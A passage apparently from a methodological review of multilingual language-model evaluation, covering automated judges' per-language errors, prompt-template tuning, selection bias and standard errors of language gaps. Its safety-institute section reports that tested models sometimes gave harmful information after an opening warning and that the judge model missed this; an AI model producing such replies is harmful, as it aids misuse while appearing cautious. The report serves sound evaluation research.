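Yeom and colleagues' MMMLU results show a similar pattern. When a program compared the chosen letter with the answer key, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. When the automated judge marked the answers, the gap was 3.8 points. Among the languages that models were asked to answer in, English ranked first under the program's marking but last under the judge's.

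Human reviewers marked 37.9 percent of a sample of MMMLU responses correct, while the judge accepted 66.0 percent. In 55 of the responses the judge accepted, the model had chosen the wrong option. For example, Aya Expanse chose A on a French question about embryos when the correct answer was C, and the judge gave it full marks. In most of the other disagreements, the option was probably right but the explanation was wrong, so the reviewers rejected the response.

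The study did not test why the judge accepted wrong options, but the judge's prompt is a plausible cause. Its instructions were to check whether the response conveyed the central fact and to overlook differences in wording. That suits short free answers, but in a multiple-choice response, a fluent explanation may make the wrong option look right. The prompt had no instruction to compare the option letters first.

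About 150 of the reviewed responses gave a wrong option, so the judge accepted roughly 37 percent of them. If it had accepted wrong options at that rate in every language and had accepted every right option, the 19.8-point gap would have shrunk to about 12.5 points. The gap shrank much further, so the judge's errors must also have favored answers to Hindi questions.

Yeom and colleagues therefore scored MMMLU with a program that checks for an exact option match. They tested it against the human reviewers, who had recorded the chosen option separately from the explanation. The program matched the reviewers on whether the option was right in 98.1 percent of cases, and matched their overall verdict in 85.6 percent, because it does not assess explanations. The researchers settled the rules for finding the option letter only after the reviewers had finished, so agreement might be slightly lower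 on new responses.

Even with exact matching, the 19.8 points reflect more than ability in Hindi. Reviewers found major defects, such as fractions that had turned into dates, in up to 10 of 24 Hindi items but only 2 of 24 English items. The effect of the question's language is therefore probably smaller than 19.8 points.

The same judge was too strict on free-text answers. Its acceptance rate was 5.7 points lower than people's on LSQA and 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA. On LSQA, its marks matched the human average when the requested answer was in English or Korean but were 14 points too low for Hindi. With about 50 responses per language, these per-language figures are uncertain by about 10 points. Even so, an evaluator could not have used the judge's error rate on LSQA to correct its MMMLU scores, because the errors on the two datasets went in opposite directions.

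### The judge's own prompt

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) varies the judge's prompt directly to show how much its wording and language matter. Four open models scored translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 in 27 languages, using nine prompting strategies, and produced about 1.07 million scores. Apart from one set of machine translations, the texts were human-written references, so a good judge should have scored them highly in every language.

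The choice of judge explained 8.7 percent of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2 percent. Particular combinations of judge and strategy explained another 5.6 percent, which means that a prompt that works well for one judge may not suit another. Translating the instructions into the language of the text, for example, had opposite effects:

| Judge | Change in average score with translated instructions |
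|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 |

Gemma's large gain may have little to do with language. Its scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low, at 2.29 for question answering, and the other strategies raised them to about the same level as the other judges' scores. Aya's biggest drop was 2.16 points in Yoruba, but Yoruba is not among the four languages for which the paper says native speakers verified the translated prompts.

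Human ratings of machine translations in African languages give better evidence that the effect of the instruction language depends on the judge. When Mehrabi and colleagues switched from English instructions that named the language to translated instructions, Gemma's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.46, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. So the earlier finding that judges do better with English instructions doesn't hold for every judge.

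The prompt can change which languages a judge appears to favor. With the plain English prompt, answers to questions in English scored 0.25 points higher than those in low-resource languages. When a few added sentences named the language and told the judge not to penalize it, the low-resource languages scored 0.20 points higher. The two groups of answers came mostly from different datasets, so neither figure shows the true difference in quality. But the answers were the same under both prompts, so the change of 0.44 points came from the judge's prompt. Gemma's odd scores with the plain prompt may account for part of that change.

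Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They gave five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, correct answers from five parallel datasets covering 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, although the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

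Kappa exaggerates a judge's inconsistency across languages when the judge accepts almost every answer, because chance agreement is then very high. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14 on a reading test, but this was not a serious failure, since it accepted 97.7 percent of the answers and its verdicts in two languages agreed about 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 had a similar kappa of 0.10 on mathematics problems, and there the failure was serious, because it accepted only 64 percent of the correct answers and its verdicts in two languages agreed only about 59 percent of the time.

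Larger models and models with multilingual training were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32, but replacing the general marking guide with a detailed one lowered it to 0.22. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of three open judges. The vote usually beat the least consistent of the three, but it beat the most consistent in only 2 of 10 comparisons.

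Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so their study can detect a judge that rejects right answers but not one that accepts wrong ones. The judge that Yeom and colleagues used on MMMLU could have done well on such a test.

### What the safety institutes learned

In a safety test, the judge must decide whether a reply is acceptable and whether it is a refusal. The joint exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model judged the replies, and people then checked its verdicts in each language. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), an early summary of the exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found discrepancies.

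The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of labels in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent), so the problem was not limited to low-resource languages. Most often, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply.

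The Japanese results show how this affects a comparison between models. The table counts replies to 400 prompts.

| Label | Marked by | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | People | 319 | 370 | 51 |
| Acceptable | Judge | 359 | 389 | 30 |
| Refusal | People | 152 | 224 | 72 |
| Refusal | Judge | 67 | 150 | 83 |

The human and automated marks ranked the models in the same order, but the safety gap was about 40 percent smaller in the judge's marks. People agreed with the judge every time it marked a reply unacceptable, so its warnings were useful, but it missed 40 of the first model's 81 unacceptable replies. The Japanese reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased their agreement with it.

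Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One prompt was about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewer judged the replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help break the law. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people often write to chatbots informally. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, and trying several judge models, prompt wordings and prompt languages.

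*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up exercise that tested AI agents that could use tools. This time the judges' instructions were machine-translated into the language of each task, and the annotation sheets did not show the judges' verdicts. Disagreement with people ranged from 15 to 36 percent for one judge and from 23 to 41 percent for the other, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The tasks were harder to judge than ordinary conversations, so the higher rates don't show that translating the instructions was a mistake. Both judges were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

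### Checking a judge in each language

These results qualify the case for replacing rigid answer matching with a judge. Hua and colleagues found that scores varied much less across templates when a judge marked the answers. But steady scores can still be wrong. A judge that accepted every answer would give the same score under every template. Using a judge also makes scores depend on the wording of the judge's prompt, where rigid matching made them depend on the wording of the reply.

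An evaluator who compares languages therefore needs the judge's error rates for each language and benchmark. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that asks whether people evaluated at least part of the data in each language, and whether the researchers documented those people's language skills. The sample should contain enough right and wrong answers to estimate h and f separately. With those estimates, the evaluator can correct a judged score:

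```
estimated accuracy = (judged score − f) / (h − f)
```

In the invented example, the correction changes the second judge's Hindi score to (81 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 60 percent, which is the true value. The correction becomes unreliable when h and f are close, because small errors in either change the result greatly.

Fifty responses per language are enough to reveal a very biased judge but not to rule out a bias of 5 points. Yeom and colleagues' uncertainty of about 10 points would fall to about 5 with 200 responses and 2.5 with 800. A new judge model or prompt would need a new check. On multiple-choice questions, a program that matches the answer letter is usually cheaper and more accurate than a judge model, provided that it can find the letter equally well in every language.

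Human reviewers can be inconsistent too. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, and some changed their minds when they read it again. For borderline safety questions, the evaluator needs at least two reviewers per language to distinguish the automated judge's errors from ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

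## Untuned prompts, tuned prompts and unequal effort

After choosing the language, answer format and scoring method, an evaluator still has to choose a wording, and usually several would work. Some evaluators use a template as its author first wrote it. Others try several and keep the highest-scoring one, often using development data (labeled items set aside for such decisions). The two approaches measure different things, and a comparison becomes unfair when one language or model gets more tries than another.

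| How the evaluator picks a template | What the score estimates | What can make a comparison unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking at scores (untuned) | What a reasonable first attempt gets | Some models trained on prompts in a similar style |
| By score on English development data, then uses it for every language | What the model does with a template that suits English | The template fits English better than other languages |
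| By score on development data in each language | What the model can do in each language after some tuning | Some languages have fewer templates or less data |
| By score for each model | What each model can do after some tuning | Some models get more effort |
| By score on the test set itself | More than the model would score on new items | Luck, which counts for more as the number of templates grows |

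AfroBench's best-template scores are an example of the last policy.

### Untuned prompts in the BLOOM project

BLOOM's developers left their evaluation prompts untuned on purpose. Volunteers wrote them before the model's release, reviewers checked them for clarity, and nobody changed them after seeing how a model answered. The developers wanted results that a new user could expect. *BLOOM* argues that the best result from many rounds of trial and error is harder to reproduce and less typical of how the model works. Tuning also requires items with known answers, which someone with a truly new task doesn't have.

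The project's English results show that reporting only the best prompt can also present luck as ability. The team ran five randomly chosen prompts on each of several tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On most of these tasks, the average score across the prompts was close to chance, although the best prompts did better. The paper attributes the success of individual prompts mainly to statistical variation.

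But untuned prompts can still favor some models. The BLOOM project took its prompts from PromptSource, a shared collection, and mT0 had been trained on prompts in the same style, though for other tasks. Another model, mTk-Instruct, had been trained on prompts with fields headed "Definition", "Input" and "Output". It did much worse than the mT0 model of the same size, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to the style of the prompts. They also cite a study that found the opposite, in which a model trained on PromptSource prompts did worse than a relative of mTk-Instruct on prompts in the latter's style.

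### XGLM at 33 percent and at 46 percent

Two papers give very different zero-shot scores for XGLM on XNLI. In a figure in *BLOOM*, five untuned prompts leave it near 33 percent, which is chance. Lin and colleagues report an average of 46.3 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues, who ran the same comparison as the BLOOM team, list the version of XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues' figure is for that version too, so model size doesn't explain the gap. The two tests differed in other ways:

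| | XGLM paper | BLOOM project |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | One English template, which did best on average on development data | Five English templates, picked at random |
| Place of the label word | Between the two sentences | At the end |
| Text that the evaluator scores | The label word and everything after it, averaged per token | The label word only |
| Languages | All 15 in XNLI | Those in BLOOM's training data |
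| XGLM's score | 46.3% | Near 33% |

The choice of languages makes almost no difference. Six of the XNLI languages, including German, Russian and Thai, were not deliberately included in BLOOM's training data. XGLM's published results average 46.2 percent over the other nine, or about 45 percent if English is also excluded.

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute BLOOM's low score to zero-shot testing with untuned prompts. That explanation only partly fits the comparison with XGLM, whose 46.3 percent was also a zero-shot score. Lin and colleagues chose XGLM's scoring rule partly by its results on XNLI development data. They also allowed the answer slot anywhere in a template, which they say helped on some tasks. A base model may handle "right? Yes," between two sentences better than a question about entailment with a label at the end, but neither project tested this. Testing each project's templates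 with the other's scoring rule would show how much the template and the scoring rule each matter.

Lin and colleagues compared templates on development data and then measured the 46.3 percent on a separate test set with 5,010 items per language, so luck in the selection can't explain the 13 points. XGLM does perform better with their template. But its 13-point lead over BLOOM's near-chance result disappears when both models get the same untuned prompts. The resulting tie at chance doesn't show which model handles inference better either.

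The XGLM paper contains a milder case of unequal effort. On XNLI, XGLM beat a GPT-3 model of similar size by 5.4 points with the same template, but the paper had compared templates only on XGLM. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a shared prompt may suit some models better than others, and they expect the effect to be small across so many tasks. On a single task, the effect could easily exceed 5 points, given how much XGLM's score varied between templates.

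### How much luck adds to the best score

With smaller test sets, luck in the selection matters more. Suppose a model has the same expected score with each of k templates, and its measured scores vary around that value in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of the k scores will, on average, exceed the expected score by

```
selection bonus = b(k) × σ

b(k) = ∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(k−1) dz
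```

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw is below z. The highest score is z when one of the k templates scores z and the other k − 1 score lower, which gives the factors in the integral.

| Templates tried | b(k) | Bonus if σ is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |

Suppose a model is equally good at English and Swahili, and the evaluator tries ten templates in English but only three in Swahili. Reporting the best score in each language creates a false English lead of about 2.8 points (6.2 − 3.4). This assumes that σ is the same in both languages and that the scores are independent. Templates that are close paraphrases of each other, or that share the same test items, usually have similar errors, which reduces the gain from picking the best score.

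The size of the false gap depends on the model. Given the standard deviations across prompts that Piccolo and colleagues found in their emotion test, trying ten prompts for one language and three for another would create a gap of about 0.9 points for GPT-6 Luna and 5 points for the small Qwen3.5-2B.

The usual remedy is to select the template on one set of items and report its score on another. If the templates are equally good, the winner's luck does not carry over to the new items, and the false gap disappears on average. But some templates may really be better than others, and then the language with more tries keeps an advantage. The next table splits the 4-point standard deviation in different ways. In the middle row, 2.5 points come from chance, as with 400 items and a score near 50 percent, and 3.1 points from real differences. (Squared, the two add up to 16.)

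| Source of the 4-point standard deviation | English bonus on new items, 10 templates | Swahili bonus on new items, 3 templates | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance and real differences | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 points |
| Real differences only | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 points |

In the bottom row, the model really does score higher in English with the winning template, but it would do just as well in Swahili if someone had written seven more Swahili templates. Using separate test items removes the part of the gap that comes from luck, but the rest remains unless the same number of templates is tried in both languages.

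### Selecting on English data

Multilingual studies often select a template in English and then use it for every language. In *MEGA*, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) tested models on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. For each dataset, they tried the English templates available in PromptSource on English validation data and used the best-performing one for all languages. They write that tuning for each language would be ideal but was too expensive.

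Using the template that scored best on English items for every language favors English, even though every language gets the same text. If r is the correlation between a template's real effects in English and in Swahili, and those effects vary equally in both languages, Swahili gains on average only r times as much as English. With ten templates, a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.5, the gain over an average template is 6.2 points in English and 3.1 in Swahili. Testing on separate items doesn't remove this gap, because the template really is better suited to English.

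Ahuja and colleagues checked their policy by tuning the prompt separately for two languages on XCOPA, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy rose in Haitian Creole and fell in Tamil. They suggest that the drop in Tamil may be due to the small validation set of 100 items, which is plausible. At an accuracy near 80 percent, each template's score on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points. If one template is really 2 points better than another and the errors are independent, the evaluator would pick the worse one more than a third of the time. The test shows that tuning by language takes more data than this, but not that it is useless.

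The full XNLI development set, with 2,490 items per language, can reveal differences that a smaller set might miss. The table compares XGLM's scores on it using the English template, human translations of that template, and whichever of the two scores higher in each language.

| Policy | Spanish | German | Chinese | Urdu | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English template | 38.2 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 46.2 |
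| Human-translated template | 50.0 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Better of the two in each language | 50.0 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 47.6 |

Choosing a prompt for each language adds only 1.4 points to the average, nearly all from Spanish and German, but it moves Spanish from last place among the 15 languages to a tie for third. An evaluator interested only in the average could reasonably skip this step, but skipping it would misidentify XGLM's weakest language. Although these scores come from the same items used to choose the prompts, a Spanish gain of nearly 12 points is far too large to be chance.

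### Whether a good template suits other models

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator tunes a template on one model and uses it for another. Ahuja and colleagues tuned prompts separately for two GPT-3.5 models but reused the GPT-3.5-Turbo prompts for GPT-4 to save money. Despite this disadvantage, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on nearly every dataset, including XNLI, where it reached 75.4 percent against 62.1. The unequal effort can't have created GPT-4's lead, though it may have made the lead look smaller than it was.

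*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* measured how well prompt rankings carry over between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 3B | | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 7B | | | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 14B | | | | 0.69 |

Prompts tuned on the 7B model would therefore keep much of their benefit on the 14B model, while prompts tuned on the 1.5B model would keep little on any of the others. These models come from one family and have similar training, so correlations between models from different developers could well be lower.

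BLOOM's translation tests include the equals-sign template that worked best for XGLM in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. BLOOM did very poorly with it, especially without demonstrations, and consistently better with a wordier template beginning "if the original version says". With one demonstration, the two templates scored within a point of each other from French to English (34.5 and 35.4 BLEU), so the equals-sign template hurt BLOOM mainly in the zero-shot setting.

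In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on English tasks with several templates each, and identified the best and worst template for each dataset. The two models had the same best template on only about 30 percent of the datasets and the same worst template on about 43 percent. With an average of 6.3 templates per dataset, two random picks would agree roughly 16 percent of the time. The models' agreement is therefore above chance, but too low for an evaluator to assume that one model's best template is also another's.

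Training a new model on only the best template in each dataset helped Qwen3 moderately and made Llama worse. Training on all the templates worked better than every method of choosing one. This part of the thesis concerns the choice of training data, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing a test template.

Sadrieh tested this more directly on four models and 11 datasets, comparing the gap between the best and worst template over a whole dataset with the average gap on single questions. A fixed ranking of the templates left 54 percent of the variation on single questions unexplained, and more than 70 percent on some inference tests. The template that scores best on average is often not the best one for a particular question. Some of this variation may be systematic and some arbitrary, and the measure can't separate them. Selecting a template can therefore raise the average score without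 making individual answers much more stable.

### Searching for one prompt that works in five languages

A developer may prefer to tune a single prompt for all languages, to avoid favoring English in the selection. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with system messages. The researchers assembled 1,000 messages at random from short components, such as "You are a mathematician" or "Let's think step by step". They tested them on Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, with questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment.

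They then trained a small model to predict how well a message would do and used it to guide an automatic search over 25 rounds. The search maximized a weighted score, with half the weight on average accuracy, a quarter on similar accuracy across languages, and the rest on giving the same answer in every language and on replies of similar length. To save computing time, the search covered only English messages.

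| Model | Average accuracy, random messages | Average accuracy, messages from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4% | 69.8% |

The random messages are a weak baseline because many contained instructions that hurt performance, such as to answer in a particular style or to translate the question into several languages first. Part of the gain came from dropping such instructions, and an ordinary short message might have done nearly as well. But dropping them can't explain the whole gain, because the search also found messages with higher average accuracy than any of the 1,000 random ones.

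The paper's abstract reports improvements of 5 to 10 percent on all four measures, but the detailed results are more mixed. The standard deviation of Llama's accuracy across languages fell from about 15 points to 6 on the moral questions but rose from about 12 to 16 on mathematics, even though the search had rewarded similar accuracy across languages. Gemma's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 66.9 to 64.0 percent. Using one message for all languages therefore involved trade-offs between tasks as well as between languages.

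Such a search suits a developer who wants a product to work equally well in several languages, but it is less suitable for measuring a language gap. If an evaluator picks a prompt because it makes the scores similar, the similarity partly reflects that choice and is weak evidence that the model is equally able in all five languages.

### What a model can do and what a user gets

The case for tuning prompts is strongest when the product's developers will tune them too. A company building a Swahili help service would try several prompts before launch, so a tuned score is a better forecast of what its customers will get. Tuning can also raise a model's scores from near chance, as it did for XGLM. Evaluators can't use near-chance scores to rank models, even if those scores accurately reflect a user's first attempt.

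People who type a single request don't benefit from tuning, so an average over untuned prompts is closer to their experience. It is still only an approximation, because volunteers on a language-model project wrote BLOOM's prompts, and ordinary users might phrase their requests differently or rephrase them after a useless reply.

Tuning has a more serious drawback in cross-lingual comparisons because it requires labeled items and people who can write templates, and both are scarcest in the languages where models tend to be weakest. Evaluators will usually try fewer prompts in those languages, so tuned scores are likely to exaggerate their gap with English. Untuned prompts avoid this bias, but a poor template in one language can still distort the result.

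An evaluator can answer both questions with one set of templates by reporting the average score over all of them and the test score of the one that did best on development data. For the second score, each language needs the same number of templates and the same amount of development data. If English has ten templates and Swahili has only three, the evaluator can draw many random sets of three from the English ten, select the best template in each set on development data, and average the selected templates' test scores. This makes use of all ten English templates, but each selection is still from three, as in Swahili.

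## Using several templates and reporting the uncertainty

In a multi-prompt evaluation, evaluators write several templates for each task, check that they mean the same thing, run them, summarize the scores and compare the results. If the evaluation compares languages, the templates must also match across them. The extra work is usually worthwhile. In Qian and colleagues' study of evaluation setups, using a single template won only 35 to 37 percent of its comparisons.

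### Writing the templates

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the population uses Nynorsk. *NorEval* (2025), a benchmark of 24 human-made datasets, has prompts in both. Three native speakers created the Bokmål prompts, some by translating English ones from the PromptSource collection by hand and some from scratch. A linguistics student then adapted them to Nynorsk for about $20 an hour. Each dataset has four to six prompts, and the benchmark has over 100. One of the summarization templates looks like this:

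| Written standard | Template |
|---|---|
| Bokmål | Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst: {article} |
| Nynorsk | Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst: {article} |

Both templates mean "Give a brief summary of the following text". They match word for word, so an evaluator can compare the two standards one template at a time. Templates in less closely related languages rarely match this well.

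*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) used several prompts per task in nine European languages: Norwegian, Finnish, Czech, French, Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and Ukrainian. The collection has 127 tasks with three to seven human-written prompts each, over 500 prompts in total. The benchmarks for six of these languages had only one prompt per task, so the researchers translated PromptSource prompts by hand and had native speakers write new ones.

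The researchers built this collection to compare sets of training text, using small models each trained on a single language. They therefore kept only tasks on which scores rose steadily during training, ended well above chance and varied little between prompts. This removed every Basque and Galician task and left 26 tasks in seven languages. The selection suits that purpose, but these tasks can't show how much templates matter in general, because they were chosen partly for low sensitivity to the prompt. The tasks also differ between languages, so subtracting a Finnish score from a French one would not measure the performance gap between the two languages.

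### Checking that they ask for the same thing

The evaluator has to decide what must stay the same before writing any variants. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends fixing the content and varying only features that should not matter, such as the role given to the model or the order of the descriptions. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data. A paraphrase that adds a criterion creates a different test. Nearly identical paraphrases make the scores look more stable than they are.

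When a study compares languages, each template needs a second check against its counterparts in the other languages. A bilingual reader can compare them side by side to confirm that they specify the same number of answers, the same format and the same amount of reasoning. This check would have caught the Japanese instruction that lost the word for "one".

A template sometimes has no full counterpart in another language. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, a grammar study of 101 languages, the researchers could not produce the full template in 14. For 12 of these they used a shorter statement naming the language, and for Egyptian and Phrygian they used a phrase that survives in the language. An evaluator should report such languages separately because their templates do not serve the same function as the full one.

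### Running them

The evaluator runs every template on the same items with the same settings and saves every reply. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) gave each template an output pattern, such as a digit from 0 to 2, and blocked any other output so that the marking program could read the replies. They tested 15 models on Japanese tasks, and most of those models on matching English tasks too. For each task, they adapted 8 to 18 templates from an English collection and translated them into Japanese by hand.

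Restricting the output generally raised zero-shot scores, but it can also lower them. The instruction-tuned version of LLM-jp-13B scored 78.3 percent on a Japanese commonsense test when it answered freely and 20.2 percent, close to chance, when the software restricted its output, so it is worth running a sample both ways in each language.

When a model gives different replies to the same prompt, evaluators can repeat each run or add new templates. New templates are usually a better use of the budget, because each one also adds another run. The rating tutorial compares the two on simulated data, using a reliability coefficient that would be 1 if the scores contained no error. Running one prompt five times raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

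### Choosing a summary

Suppose a model gets these invented scores with five matched pairs of templates:

| Template | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| 3 | 72 | 63 | 9 |
| 4 | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| 5 | 74 | 65 | 9 |

The size of the language gap depends on how the evaluator summarizes them:

| Summary | English | Swahili | Gap | Question it answers |
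|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.0 | 63.0 | 8.0 | How well does the model do on average over the templates? |
| Median | 72.0 | 63.0 | 9.0 | How well does it do with a middling template? |
| Maximum | 74.0 | 65.0 | 9.0 | What could a developer get by trying all five? |
| Worst case | 66.0 | 62.0 | 4.0 | How badly can an unlucky choice turn out? |
| Sharpe score | 68.6 | 62.2 | 6.4 | How well does it do if unsteady scores count against it? |

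A quantile is the score that a chosen share of templates falls below, and the median is the 50% quantile. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest using the 5% quantile for users with no experience of writing prompts and the 95% quantile for experts. Estimating those two quantiles takes dozens of templates, because with five the evaluator has little more than the worst and best scores.

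Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score across templates for developers who will build one fixed template into a product, and the mean for those who want to show how well a model performs across different wordings. The two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, two older models, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B, shared first place with a maximum of 74 percent, but their means were only 17 and 15 percent.

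Mizrahi and colleagues also advise checking the maximum score on new items. *NorEval* reports the highest score over all prompts, as do Oepen and colleagues, and that score includes the selection bonus described earlier.

The Sharpe score comes from Sakai and colleagues, who adapted it from a measure of investment performance. It divides the mean score μ by a penalty that grows with the standard deviation σ over the templates:

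```
Sharpe score = μ / (α × σ + 1)
```

The evaluator chooses α, which sets the size of the penalty. At 0 the result is the mean, and the default is 1. When Sakai and colleagues raised α from 0 to 2, the model ranking hardly changed on two Japanese tasks but changed often on others, including natural language inference. After training on that task, 10 of the 15 models scored between 90.9 and 91.9 percent on it, so even a small penalty could reorder them.

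The formula has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the units. The Sharpe scores in the table come from scores between 0 and 1, converted to percentages at the end. If the evaluator enters percentages instead, English gets 71 / (3.46 + 1), or 15.9, and Swahili gets 63 / (1.22 + 1), or 28.3. The model would then appear much better at Swahili.

The other weakness comes from the floor effect described earlier. If a model is only guessing in Swahili, the penalty may fall mainly on its English score and shrink the language gap. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately avoids both problems.

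### The standard error of a language gap

A gap between two mean scores is uncertain because other templates or other items would have given different results. Suppose each language has its own k templates and its own n items, all chosen independently. For scores near 50 percent, the standard error of the gap in points is

```
standard error = √( 2 × ( σ²/k + 2,500/n ) )
```

Here σ is the standard deviation that comes from the choice of template. The 2,500 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when half the answers are right, and the 2 is there because both languages contribute error. With σ at 4 points and 1,000 items:

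```
one template per language:    √( 2 × (16.0 + 2.5) ) = 6.1 points
five templates per language:  √( 2 × ( 3.2 + 2.5) ) = 3.4 points
```

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, or 12 points with one template and 7 with five. Noise could therefore easily explain an 8-point gap in the first case but not in the second. The item part stays at 2.5 because all five templates use the same 1,000 items. (It would shrink a little if the model's answers changed from template to template.)

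Extra templates help some models more than others. The top and bottom rows of the next table use standard deviations like those of GPT-6 Luna and the small Qwen3.5-2B in the emotion study described earlier.

| Template standard deviation | 1 template, 1,000 items | 5 templates, 1,000 items | 1 template, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 points | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
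| 7.3 points | 10.6 | 5.1 | 10.3 |

For the steadiest model, using ten times as many items helps more than using five times as many templates, but for the other two models the extra items make almost no difference.

Five templates give an evaluator only a rough estimate of σ. If their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly lie between 2.4 and 11.5, assuming a normal distribution. With ten templates and the same standard deviation, the range is 2.8 to 7.3. The rating tutorial recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for this reason.

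### What pairing changes

The formula above assumes that the errors in the two languages are uncorrelated. If both languages use the same items, a hard question is likely to lower both scores, and part of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The same happens when each template in one language has a counterpart in the other. The table shows the standard error for 1,000 items and a template standard deviation of 4 points, assuming that the errors in the two languages have a correlation of 0.5 wherever items or templates are paired.

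| Design | 1 template | 5 templates | 20 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing paired | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Items paired | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Templates paired | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Both paired | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With one template, pairing the templates helps most. With 20, template error is already small and pairing the items helps more.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real figure can vary widely. In the XGLM results with four templates and four languages, the correlation between a template's effects in two languages ranged from about −0.1 for English and Spanish to 0.9 for Chinese and Hindi. Four templates are too few for reliable estimates, but the evaluator can't assume pairing will always help.

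With paired templates, the evaluator can calculate the uncertainty from the gaps. In the invented English and Swahili example, the five gaps have a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3.3. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 1.5. With only five templates, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 2.8 instead of the usual 2, so the interval runs from 3.9 to 12.1 points.

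That interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. The evaluator can include it with a paired bootstrap, which Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) used in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* to compare two translations of the same test items. They drew about 5,000 random samples of items, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference for each sample. For a language gap, each sample must keep all of an item's results together, across both languages and every template. The evaluator should also redraw the templates for each sample. With five templates, redrawing makes the template part of the standard error about 11 percent too small.

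An evaluator can pair only items that exist in both languages. In the translated benchmarks that Thellmann and colleagues examined, the German version of the HellaSwag validation set lacked 63 items, and the Spanish, French and Italian versions lacked four each. The evaluator should compare only items that appear in every version.

Pairing templates can conflict with having native speakers write them. If Swahili speakers write five templates without seeing the English ones, there is no reason to match Swahili template 3 with English template 3. The evaluator then has to use the formula for unpaired templates and accept a wider interval.

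### Estimating 100 templates from a few runs

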